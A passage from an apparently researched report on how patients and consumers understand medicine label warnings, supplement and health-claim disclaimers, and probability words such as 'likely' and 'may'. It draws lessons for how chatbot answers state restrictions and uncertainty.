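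Other research on pictures is mixed. *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels* (Hwang, Tram and Knarr, 2005) tested five labels on 130 patients in Toronto. Everyone explained three of the labels correctly with or without illustrations, so pictures could not improve those results. For the two most complex labels, only 34% to 55% of explanations were completely correct when patients saw the text alone, which left much more room for improvement.

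The strongest evidence for icons comes from a warning for pregnant women. Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, review 28 studies of label wording, including one of 132 women who were pregnant, breastfeeding or both. About 76% understood the standard warning and 79% understood a simplified text, but 94% understood the simplified text with an icon. Simplifying the text alone improved understanding much more in Wolf's experiment, so the benefit of rewriting seems to depend on the message and on how bad the original was.

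The review supports using plain language and giving one instruction at a time. It includes a study of 85 adults, in which researchers recommended replacing "external" with "on your skin" and "prolonged or excessive exposure" to sunlight with "limit your time in the sun". In one study of dosage instructions, 90% of patients understood "Take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m.", compared with 83% for "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". But Maghroudi and colleagues found no study that had measured how effective specific features of the text were, taking patients' health literacy into account, so writers have little guidance on which part of a rewrite matters most.

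The UK medicines regulator, MHRA, requires the plainer skin warning, "Use this medicine only on your skin", on creams, lotions, gels and similar products that people can buy from a pharmacy without a prescription (*Label Warnings Guidance*, 2026). *Warning Statements*, UK guidance from September 2019, already required this wording. Both documents still use "for external use only" to explain which products the rule covers, but that explanation is for manufacturers, who know what the phrase means.

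MHRA also asks companies to write "take" for medicines that people swallow and "use" or "apply" for others, so that the verb conveys part of the restriction. The regulator doesn't always follow its own advice. In its suggested label for diclofenac, a painkiller that also comes as a gel, it asks people to read the leaflet before "taking" the product, even in the entry for versions that go on the skin.

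Plain wording can't make up for too many warnings. Wolf recommends no more than two on a bottle, because patients ignored labels when there were too many. Catlin and Brass add that drawing attention to one warning may take it away from others, an effect that researchers have not studied systematically. They also cite a study of paracetamol labels in which clearer statements about organ damage and what to do after an overdose led people to give more accurate accounts of how they would act. It may therefore be worth adding some words to a warning about a serious harm, even if that means leaving out a less important one.

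In *Refining Prescription Warning Labels Using Patient Feedback* (2016), Shiyanbola, Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 people about redesigned labels. Several wanted to know why they should follow an instruction, and one asked whether taking the medicine without food would make them "violently ill". People also preferred warnings on the front of the bottle, partly because a warning on the side seemed less important. The researchers collected opinions about labels and did not observe whether giving a reason changed what anyone took.

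### Correct use is harder than comprehension

All three studies of the "external" label and its replacement measured what patients could explain, not whether they swallowed a lotion at home. Self-selection and actual use studies of non-prescription drugs go beyond testing what people understand.

Catlin and Brass describe a comprehension study of the label for omeprazole, a heartburn drug, in which 95% of participants understood that the dose was one tablet and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row. But when other participants could choose and use the drug for themselves, 19% failed at least one of the label's six conditions for taking it. About 21% did not follow the recommended course, and 5% took more doses than they should have.

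Small errors add up, as in the lovastatin study. An independent 3.5% chance of failing each of the six conditions would be enough to produce the 19%.

Besides the difficulty of combining the conditions, people applying a label to themselves need facts that are not on it. The lovastatin conditions included cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines. A woman might understand that the drug is for people within a certain cholesterol range and still choose wrongly because she misremembers her last test result. In a comprehension study, the researchers can supply such facts in an imaginary case.

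People's beliefs can also make a label less effective, and better wording will have little effect on someone who has already decided that the label doesn't matter. Catlin and Brass cite research on another group of heartburn drugs, the H2 blockers, in which 54% of buyers chose the product although they did not meet the conditions on the label. In a study of the same group of drugs, 68% of participants said that the packaging had little or no influence on their decision. Some people believe that drugs on open sale are essentially free of risk, even when taken incorrectly.

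Comprehension still matters. About 24% of people who used products containing paracetamol knew both that it was an active ingredient and that they should not take two such products together. Diaries showed that the others were more likely to depart from the directions. Those who knew both facts may also have been more careful in general, so the link doesn't prove that teaching the others would have changed their behaviour. But someone who doesn't know that two products contain the same drug has no reason to avoid combining them.

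Catlin and Brass also note that small departures from a label usually affect neither safety nor how well the drug works, and that non-prescription drugs have a very good safety record overall. They argue for requiring high rates of correct behaviour where a mistake could cause serious harm. By that standard, misunderstanding the time of day to take a tablet matters less than swallowing a toxic skin product.

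People who understand "For external use only" should be more likely to apply it correctly than people who understand the omeprazole or lovastatin labels. It has one condition, which applies to everyone who uses the product, so nobody has to look up a test result or decide whether they belong to a special group. Users mostly need to know that "external" means "on the skin". This is a reason to expect a clear restriction on a single use to work better than a long list of eligibility rules, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

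### When a label is not enough

FDA has concluded that a label alone cannot give people what they need to choose and use some drugs properly. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets companies add another step to the purchase or use of such a drug. One example, from FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*, is a questionnaire to find out whether the drug is right for the buyer. The rule took effect in May 2025 after two postponements, according to Avalere Health's *ACNU Provides a New FDA Approval Pathway for Prescription-to-OTC Drugs*.

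AstraZeneca has tested something similar for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin. In a six-month trial called TACTiC, 1,196 people entered their age, cholesterol values, blood pressure, other medicines and similar details into a web app, which then returned "do not use", "ask a doctor" or "OK to use". The app's initial result matched a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of participants. People still had to supply accurate facts, but the software combined them.

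The two studies are not a fair test of an app against a label, although this result looks much better than the 3 out of 209 in the lovastatin study. AstraZeneca's *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)* lists a single group of participants, so nobody made the same decision from a label alone. Cleveland Clinic's *Web app enables safe effective nonprescription statin use* also reports that the trial focused on people likely to be suitable for the drug. It is easier to decide correctly that such people can take it than to catch the ones who should not. Still, the trial shows that a large group of consumers could answer the questions well enough for the app to reach the right result in most cases.

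### From a label to a chat answer

The findings about words should carry over best from labels to chatbots. A reader who has trouble with "external" on a bottle will probably have trouble with it on a screen, and a formula that rates the phrase as easy will still underestimate its difficulty. "Not for internal consumption" has the same problem. The difference between being able to explain a restriction and following it should also carry over, especially if an answer contains several conditions that depend on the reader's health. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, because the Shreveport patients were not representative of chatbot users.

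A label has a large advantage over a restriction in a chat answer because it is there every time the patient picks up the bottle, even weeks after the pharmacist has explained how to use the medicine. The man who ate sodium bromide for three months would have had to remember any qualifier in the chat or look up the conversation again. Anyone else in the house who found the container would not have seen the qualifier.

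However, a label is the same for every buyer and cannot ask about their circumstances. Catlin and Brass see this as one of its main limits and suggest that pharmacists could help by asking customers. A chatbot can also ask before it answers, as ChatGPT did in the 404 Media test, and then leave out restrictions that are irrelevant to the user's plans. The benefit depends on the chatbot asking the right question and the user answering accurately, as in the TACTiC trial.

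A label is easier to test, however, because its wording is fixed. MHRA notes that many of its recommended warnings have already been tested with users, and asks companies to take care that changes do not confuse patients. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so even if researchers found that nearly everyone understood "use it only on your skin", the next user might get "for topical application" instead.

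## Evidence disclaimers on food and supplement labels

Some American food and supplement labels carry a disclaimer about the evidence for a health benefit, such as "the scientific evidence is limited and inconclusive". Readers don't have to work out whether the disclaimer applies to them, as they do with a restriction on using a medicine. It only has to make them less sure that the product works. FDA and several other groups have tested whether such disclaimers have this effect.

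### Why American labels carry these disclaimers

FDA used to allow a label to link a food or supplement to a lower risk of disease only if there was "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supported the link. By that standard, it refused to authorise four such claims for supplements. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), an appeals court held that the refusal violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because FDA had no proof that the claims would still mislead people if they carried a disclaimer. *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), a comment by Federal Trade Commission staff, explains that FDA then began to allow less well-supported claims if the label indicated how strong the evidence was.

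The supplements might not work, but the government had not claimed that they threatened anyone's health or safety, as the D.C. Circuit (1999) repeated in a later ruling in the same case. FDA's disclaimers therefore only had to correct a belief about benefits.

In 2003 the FDA sorted health claims into four levels. Level A claims met the old standard and needed no disclaimer. Claims at levels B, C and D had progressively weaker support and needed one.

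### Adjectives and grades

Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, report an FDA experiment with 1,920 shoppers at five American malls. The researchers treated the claim for orange juice with calcium (osteoporosis) as level A, tuna with omega-3 (heart disease) as level B, eggs with selenium (cancer) as level C and spaghetti sauce with lycopene (cancer) as level D.

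Each shopper saw two products, one with a disclaimer and one control. The control had no claim, a plain statement such as "High in calcium", or a health claim without a disclaimer. After looking at the front of the package, shoppers rated how certain the scientific evidence was, from 1 to 7. They then saw the nutrition information and rated how likely the food was to reduce the risk of the disease.

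Derby and Levy tested four ways of describing the evidence. The table shows how each looked at level B and the trend in rated certainty from level B to level D. A positive trend means that shoppers became less certain as the disclaimer described weaker evidence, which is the effect a disclaimer should have.

| Format | Disclaimer at level B | Trend (standardised units) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
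| Words after the claim | "promising but not conclusive" | 0.053 | 0.636 |
| Words before the claim | "promising but not conclusive" | −0.021 | 0.848 |
| Grade in a sentence | FDA gave the evidence a "B" on a scale from A to D | 0.241 | 0.023 |
| Grade in a picture | A tick beside "B. Moderate Evidence" in a list of four grades | 0.331 | 0.002 |

The adjectives made little difference in either position. Shoppers who read that the evidence was "very limited and preliminary" were about as certain of it as those who read "promising but not conclusive". This may be partly because each person saw only one phrase and had nothing to compare it with. But a side-by-side comparison didn't help much. FTC describes a test in which the International Food Information Council Foundation asked people to rank four claims with FDA's wording by strength of support, and only 22% ranked them correctly. About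 4% would do so by guessing, so the wording did convey something. Yet a third of the participants thought the weakest claim had the strongest support, more than the quarter expected from guessing.

With letter grades, shoppers' average ratings put the claims in the right order, but individual ratings varied widely. Among shoppers who saw the lycopene claim with a "D" grade given in a sentence, 40% still rated the certainty of the evidence at 5 or higher out of 7.

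Shoppers who saw the tuna claim with a "B" grade, or the egg claim with a "C", were more certain of the evidence than those who saw the same claim with no disclaimer. Only the "D" on the spaghetti sauce made shoppers less certain.

Shoppers had some reason to respond this way. Under FDA's system, a claim with no disclaimer had the strongest support, but the label did not carry an "A" or explain the system. Shoppers gave these claims average scores of only 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7, apparently treating them as ordinary advertising. Someone who expects advertising to exaggerate would see a "B" from FDA as a good sign.

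### When certainty falls and perceived benefit does not

Health claims made shoppers think the food was more likely to protect them from the disease. Derby and Levy expected a suitable disclaimer to reverse some of this effect, but the letter grades did not significantly reduce perceived benefit for any of the four products. Even the "D" on the spaghetti sauce, which made people less certain of the evidence, did little to change their view of the sauce.

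Giving people more information did not solve the problem. About a quarter of the shoppers read a one-page summary of the research on one of the claims, then saw a label that mentioned only the nutrient. On average, they were more certain of the evidence than shoppers who saw only the health claim on a label, without a disclaimer. Those whose summary described major weaknesses in the research still rated the evidence no lower than the claim-only group did, and rated the product's benefits about the same.

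Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers read both the claim and the disclaimer as marketing. A mild disclaimer may make the manufacturer seem balanced and so make the claim more believable, while a claim that sounds too confident may put people off. When the researchers removed "may" from "may reduce the risk", shoppers became slightly more certain of the evidence (a borderline result) but rated the food as less important to a healthy diet. The lower importance rating is weak support for the theory because it was the only significant result among four outcomes, and four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 19% of the time.

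### Olive oil, omega-3 and green tea

FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* describes a larger online experiment, run from March to May 2007 with a planned sample of 7,440 adults. The first experiment used hypothetical claims, but this one used disclaimers that FDA had already allowed. They covered omega-3 and heart disease (level B), olive oil and heart disease (level C), and green tea and two cancers (level D). Each person saw one label, for either a food or a supplement.

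FDA compared its own wording with a grade introduced by the phrase "FDA says that the science behind this claim is". The table shows how much each disclaimer changed average ratings from those for the same claim without a disclaimer. "Evidence" is the rated strength of the science on a five-point scale, and "benefit" is the rated likelihood that the product would reduce the risk of the disease. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (*p* < 0.05).

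| Claim | Disclaimer | Food: evidence | Food: benefit | Supplement: evidence | Supplement: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega-3, heart disease (B) | Words | −0.83* | +0.13 | +0.31 | −0.20 |
| Omega-3, heart disease (B) | Grade | −0.23 | +0.92* | +0.52* | +0.54* |
| Olive oil, heart disease (C) | Words | −1.35* | −0.14 | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| Olive oil, heart disease (C) | Grade | −1.22* | +0.54* | −1.13* | +0.37 |
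| Green tea, breast cancer (D) | Words | −1.60* | −0.89* | −1.32* | −1.20* |
| Green tea, breast cancer (D) | Grade | −2.22* | −0.29 | −1.62* | +0.31 |
| Green tea, prostate cancer (D) | Words | −2.59* | −0.98* | −0.69 | −1.17* |
| Green tea, prostate cancer (D) | Grade | −2.58* | −0.47* | −1.02* | +0.05 |

The wording worked better here than in the mall experiment. On foods, it lowered ratings of the evidence at all three levels. For green tea, it also lowered the perceived benefit by about a point on both foods and supplements. FDA concluded that its disclaimers communicated weak evidence reasonably well but often failed to distinguish level B from level A.

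The olive oil results show most clearly how readers can take in a disclaimer about evidence without changing their view of the product. On the food label, the worded disclaimer lowered the evidence rating by 1.35 points but the perceived benefit by only 0.14. The second figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so the disclaimer may have modestly reduced perceived benefit, but by less than it reduced the evidence rating. When the label used a "C" instead of words, people thought the

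science was weaker but also thought the product was better.

The grade may have backfired partly because it came with FDA's name. An "A" raised the perceived benefit of the two level A supplements by 1.21 and 1.32 points, as an official endorsement might. FDA also tried adding a note that the grade was not a rating of the product's quality, safety or overall healthfulness, but this had no significant effect on any rating. The grades' one advantage was that a "C" or "D" on a food made people less likely to think it would prevent diseases that the claim hadn't mentioned.

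### Disclaimers that address the benefit itself

The green tea disclaimers probably worked better because they stated a conclusion as well as describing weak evidence. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* (Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman, 2019) quotes the disclaimers that FDA wrote in 2005. Each described two or three small studies with conflicting results, then gave FDA's conclusion that green tea was "highly unlikely" to reduce the risk of the cancer. Readers who see only a "D" or "very limited evidence" have to draw their own conclusion about whether green tea works. The olive oil and green tea claims also differed in other ways, including the disease, so the comparison is only suggestive.

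Berhaupt-Glickstein and colleagues tested seven real wordings of the green tea claim, which came from a long dispute between FDA and the tea company Fleminger. Each of 1,335 Americans aged 55 or over read one wording. About half read about green tea and cancer, and the rest read about an invented juice and an invented disease. The table shows average ratings for four of the green tea wordings.

| Author and year | Description of the evidence | Strength of evidence (13-point scale) | Reduction in cancer risk (7-point scale) |
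|---|---|---|---|
| Fleminger, 2010 | FDA has found "credible evidence", though it is limited | 4.70 | 2.59 |
| Federal court, 2012 | FDA has found "very little scientific evidence" | 3.23 | 2.06 |
| FDA, 2011 | "FDA does not agree" that green tea may reduce the risk | 2.38 | 1.98 |
| FDA, 2005 (prostate cancer) | A reduction in risk is "highly unlikely" | 2.43 | 1.81 |

Here perceived evidence, perceived benefit and interest in buying the tea fell together. Fleminger's three wordings raised purchase intentions by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale compared with FDA's 2005 wording on prostate cancer, after the researchers adjusted for habits such as already drinking green tea. But the wording explained only about 3% of the variation in intentions, and people reported only what they would buy. For the invented juice, the wording did not change how much protection people expected.

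Plain statements about studies that found no benefit can also make readers think the science is much less certain. FTC staff tested print advertisements for a fictional antioxidant supplement. When the advertisement said scientists had "proven" that the supplement reduced the risk of cancer and added "It's a fact!", about 58% of readers thought scientists were sure. This fell to 22% when the advertisement called the evidence promising but not yet certain, to 10% when it mentioned that some studies had found no protection, and to 5% when a boxed warning said that most studies had found none.

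The first advertisement was worded far more confidently than FDA's "may reduce the risk", so readers' certainty could fall further. In a later test of the boxed warning, a third of readers still rated the certainty of the evidence above the midpoint of the scale. FTC staff suggest that the box may have contradicted the advertisement instead of qualifying it, leaving readers unsure which to believe.

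### Why weak evidence can still be enough

A reader who accepts that the evidence is weak can still reasonably think the product might help, because "limited evidence" can mean that few people have studied the question. Someone who had never connected eggs with cancer learns from the label that there may be a link, and from the disclaimer only that scientists are unsure of it.

They may also have little to lose by trying it. In the earlier formula for the action threshold, suppose the benefit *b* is 1 and the harm *h* is only 0.05, for a wasted purchase. The threshold is then 1/1.05, or about 95%. If the disclaimer persuades a shopper that there is an 80% chance the product does nothing, buying it still has an expected value of

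0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

and the shopper has reason to buy it. The disclaimer would have to make them almost certain that it was useless before they stopped.

This reasoning is sensible for tuna or green tea but would be dangerous for sodium bromide, because a reader told only that the evidence of benefit is limited wouldn't learn that the product can poison them.

### The notice on dietary supplements

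Many supplements carry a different disclaimer. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies describe how an ingredient affects the body's normal functions, as in "calcium builds strong bones". FDA does not review the evidence for these "structure/function" claims before the product goes on sale. Instead, the label must carry the notice "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration", followed by a sentence stating that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

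The first sentence tells readers that FDA hasn't checked the claim, but not whether the claim is true. The second is closer to a use restriction, since it excludes using the product as a medicine. But it refers to the company's intent, and a buyer may intend to use the product differently.

In 2015, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital published a review in *Health Affairs* of 11 studies of the disclaimer on supplement labels. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* reports that consumers either overlooked the disclaimer or said it did not change their view of the product. In randomised tests, people had much the same opinion of the supplement whether or not they saw the disclaimer. Many still believed that FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it had not. According to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, many dismissed the disclaimer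 as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

Two experiments compared the notice with a warning. The notice generally did not change how effective or safe people believed supplements were, although heavy users reacted to the messages differently from light users and non-users.

Part of the reason may be that many people misunderstand the law. In the review's largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that an agency such as FDA must approve herbal and weight-loss products for effectiveness before they go on sale. Anyone who believes this will find the notice confusing and could reasonably take it for a legal formality.

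Teaching people how supplements are regulated does seem to help. In the first of another pair of experiments, researchers varied what they told people about FDA approval of a supplement for the immune system, which made no significant difference to beliefs about its safety or effectiveness. In the second, participants who were taught how the 1994 law regulates supplements rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did. The lesson gave them the background to see why a lack of evaluation matters. But it is far too long to fit on a bottle, and lower ratings don't show that people would later buy fewer supplements.

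The notice may soon become less prominent. FDA regulations require it on every label panel with a structure/function claim. In December 2025, FDA announced in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) that it would not enforce this requirement while it considered dropping it, partly to reduce clutter. Companies must still print the notice somewhere on the label and link it to each claim, for example with an asterisk. This may change little, since many people already overlook the notice, but a reader who looks only at the front of the bottle could now see just the claim and an asterisk.

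### What people infer from "supports heart health"

Structure/function claims, such as "supports heart health", are not supposed to promise protection from disease. But a person worried about heart attacks may well infer that a pill with this claim prevents them, just as someone looking for a salt substitute may infer that a chemical named in an AI assistant's answer is safe to eat. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) used two online surveys, with 4,403 American adults in total, to test whether people make this inference from supplement labels.

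In the first survey, 2,239 people each saw one of four labels for fish oil. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent heart attacks or strokes, but 53.9% of those who saw a label with no health claim thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. Among those whose label said "supports heart health", 62.5% thought so.

Another label had the claim that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front, and FDA's disclaimer that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive" in smaller type on the back. Of the people who saw it, 60.3% expected protection from heart attacks, which was also significantly more than among people who saw no claim. The researchers did not test the same claim without its disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have had some effect, but not enough to cancel the effect of the claim.

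For the second survey, the researchers invented a supplement called Viadin H, so nobody could already have an opinion about it. About 40% of people who saw a label about the heart thought the supplement would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw a label about the brain. The labels about the brain had a similar effect on beliefs about dementia.

Some participants may have answered carelessly, since some said Viadin H would prevent cancer or osteoporosis when they had no reason to think so. But careless answers should be about equally common for every label, so they can't explain the gap between the heart and brain labels. The surveys also didn't test whether anyone would buy the products.

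The labels made no significant difference to people who already took fish oil. Among those who did not, a label saying "supports heart health" raised the share who expected it to protect against heart attacks from 43.3% to 56.0%. Assadourian and colleagues conclude that regulating label claims may matter most for new supplements, which people know little about.

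## "Likely", "may" and "the study suggests" in reports of science

Disclaimers on food and supplement labels are mostly whole sentences, but scientists and journalists often express doubt with a single word, such as "likely" or "may", or a short opening such as "the study suggests". Researchers have measured what probability readers infer from these hedges and how the hedges change ratings of a finding. A few have also looked at whether people still have a hedge in mind when they later act on a claim or pass it on.

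### What number readers take from "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret the words as defined. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each word was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. The table compares the median answers with and without a range in the sentence.

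| Term | IPCC meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The medians for "likely" are close to what the IPCC intended, but individual readers differed widely. A quarter of the volunteers took even "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Each person was fairly consistent from sentence to sentence, and neither age, sex nor attitudes to climate change explained the differences between people. The poor results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may be partly due to the wording of the sentences, because three of the six contained a second negative, such as the claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

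Such differences can change what people do. Suppose two readers weigh benefit and harm in the same way, and both will use a product only if they think the chance of harm is below 33%, the threshold in the earlier example. They read that the product is "very likely" safe. One takes this to mean 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of harm, and uses the product. The other takes it to mean 65%, which leaves a 35% chance, and doesn't use it.

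Putting a range in the sentence reduced the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped only slightly, even though readers could reopen it with one click. When the range is beside the word, readers see what the word means every time. Readers also gave narrower estimates when the ranges were narrower, so they were paying attention to the numbers.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary, 27% of people interpreted the words as the IPCC did. That share rose, but only to 40%, when people also saw the numerical ranges.

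The official definitions may be partly to blame. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than those people use in daily life. He and his colleagues based alternative definitions on how Americans used the words. These matched about 40% of the estimates from Australian and British readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

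Professionals can differ just as widely. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. The lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high because it could be fatal.

People also use "likely" for whatever seems typical. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen describes a study of this in a lecture (Teigen, 2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*). Participants saw a chart of the possible costs of a highway, and 79% said that a cost of 100 to 110 million dollars was "likely". That range had a probability of only 16%, but it was in the middle of the chart. Few participants used the word for costs at either end, which had the same probability. The "likely" in the bromide sentence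 might likewise mean only that cleaning is a typical use.

### Words that point towards an event or away from it

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but leave readers with different impressions. "There is a chance of rain" draws attention to the chance that it will rain, while "rain is not certain" draws attention to the chance that it won't. Teigen calls this property directionality.

He first demonstrated it with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the price of oil would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When a different group learned that the price had reached $20, two thirds thought the first forecaster was more right. The word "possible" drew attention to the outcome that occurred, even though people took it to mean a lower probability.

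Teigen and his colleague Brun later developed a test for directionality in which people finish a sentence such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…". People usually continue with a reason for a rise, such as greater demand. When the sentence is "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…", they usually give a reason why prices might not rise, such as new oil fields.

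The direction of a phrase can also change the advice people give. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment in which Teigen and Brun told people about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. The researchers chose two phrases that both suggest a probability of about 30% to 35%.

| What participants read about the treatment | Share who would advise Marianne to try it |
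|---|---|
| There is "some possibility" that it will help | Nearly all |
| It is "quite uncertain" that it will help | About a third |
| A numerical probability | 58% |

Under the expected-value formula, the two phrases should have led to the same advice, because the probability and the stakes were the same. Teigen's explanation is that such phrases also convey the speaker's recommendation. Someone who hears that a treatment is "quite uncertain" to help may infer that the speaker would not bother with it, which is an implicature in Grice's sense. The participants were advising a fictional patient, so the experiment measured stated advice, not actual treatment decisions.

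Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that the direction of a probability phrase also affects how people see the evidence. In one experiment, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

| Measure | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
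| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise outside the models' range | 60% | 11% |

People who read "unlikely" gave the event a slightly higher probability, but nearly all thought about why it would not happen. The paper also cites a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The effect on worry is less consistent. In another experiment by the same researchers, 802 people were about equally concerned about a temperature forecast whichever phrase it used.

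If these results extend to product warnings, "unlikely to poison you" and "a small chance of poisoning" could affect readers quite differently, even when both describe the same probability. The second phrase at least gets the reader thinking about poisoning.

"Can" and "may" also draw attention to an event, but they leave its probability open. Teigen found that people explaining why something was risky rarely mentioned how probable the harm was. They preferred to say, for example, that when climbing a mountain "you can fall and be killed". Such words draw the reader's attention to the harm in a warning, and to the benefit in a claim that a food "may reduce the risk" of a disease, which might be one reason why shoppers see such claims as good news.

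### When readers hear a hedge as tact

People also hedge to be polite. A friend who says "you might have misread the timetable" may be quite sure that you have. A listener who takes the hedge as tact will assume the speaker has a higher probability in mind.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine a family doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop insomnia, and to imagine the same news about deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% fitted what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor had been unsure or had wanted to break the news gently.

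Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. The table gives the average probability people chose as the best fit.

| How the participant understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Overall, people thought "possible" deafness was more probable than "possible" insomnia. This difference disappeared among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure about both, as it should if assumptions about tact caused it. But participants explained the doctor's motive after they rated the probabilities. Some may have had another reason for rating deafness as probable, and only then concluded that the doctor was being polite.

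Listeners have good reason to suspect that a speaker is hedging out of tact. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell an imaginary friend about a 50% chance of bad news, choosing from a list of phrases that ran from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". In about 42% of the answers analysed, people said they had been trying to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong. When the news was that the friend's car might break down, 51% of those who were being tactful chose a phrase that meant less than 50%, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform their friend.

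Even a word for certainty can make a claim less believable. In a study that Teigen describes, people found the plain statement that Jack has two cars more believable than the statement that it is certain he has two. He suggests that mentioning certainty implies that somebody has doubted the claim, or makes a fact sound like a judgment.

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so they cannot show how often people read an assistant's hedge as tact rather than doubt. The difference would matter most when the hedge is on a restriction. If an assistant says "this may not be suitable for eating", a reader who takes it as a polite refusal would leave the substance alone, while one who takes it as real doubt might think it was worth trying.

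### Generic, past-tense and hedged findings

Scientists often state their results as generics, general claims with no quantity or scope, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people interpret a finding differently when it is in the past tense or hedged.

The researchers took 18 conclusions from recent articles in leading psychology and medical journals and wrote each in three forms. The generic form might say that a vaccine "is safe", and the past-tense form might say that it "was safe". The hedged form added "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant read all 18 conclusions, six in each form. Across the study, every conclusion appeared in every form, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the finding.

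The 432 participants included 192 laypeople, whom the researchers defined as having no more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025. People and models used five-point scales to rate three things:

- generalizability, from "only to the people studied" to "all people"
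- credibility
- impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their thinking.

The table shows how each form changed the average rating compared with the generic. All six differences were statistically significant.

| Form | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

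Both changes made the finding seem to apply less widely, as a careful writer would want, but the effects were small. The scale spans four points, so a fall of 0.30 is less than a tenth of its range. Hedging had its smallest effect on impact, the rating closest to action. This fits the pattern in which a qualifier changes beliefs more than decisions, but the impact scale combines using a finding with merely reading more about it.

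The past tense reduced generalizability at least as much as a hedge did, and it slightly raised credibility. "The treatment was effective" limits the claim to what happened in the study without expressing doubt that it happened. This suggests a writer can narrow a claim, as a use restriction does, without making it sound doubtful.

The past tense had less effect on laypeople, the readers who most needed it. Compared with the generic, it lowered psychologists' generalizability ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. For a hedge, the difference was 0.17 points. The averages in the table therefore slightly overstate how much either change affected laypeople, who still thought past-tense findings applied much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

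The groups also differed when they read the generics. The next table shows how far each group's ratings were from laypeople's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32* | −0.22* | −0.18* |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48* | −0.24* | −0.17 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25* | +1.05* | +0.55* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53* | +0.69* | +0.42* |

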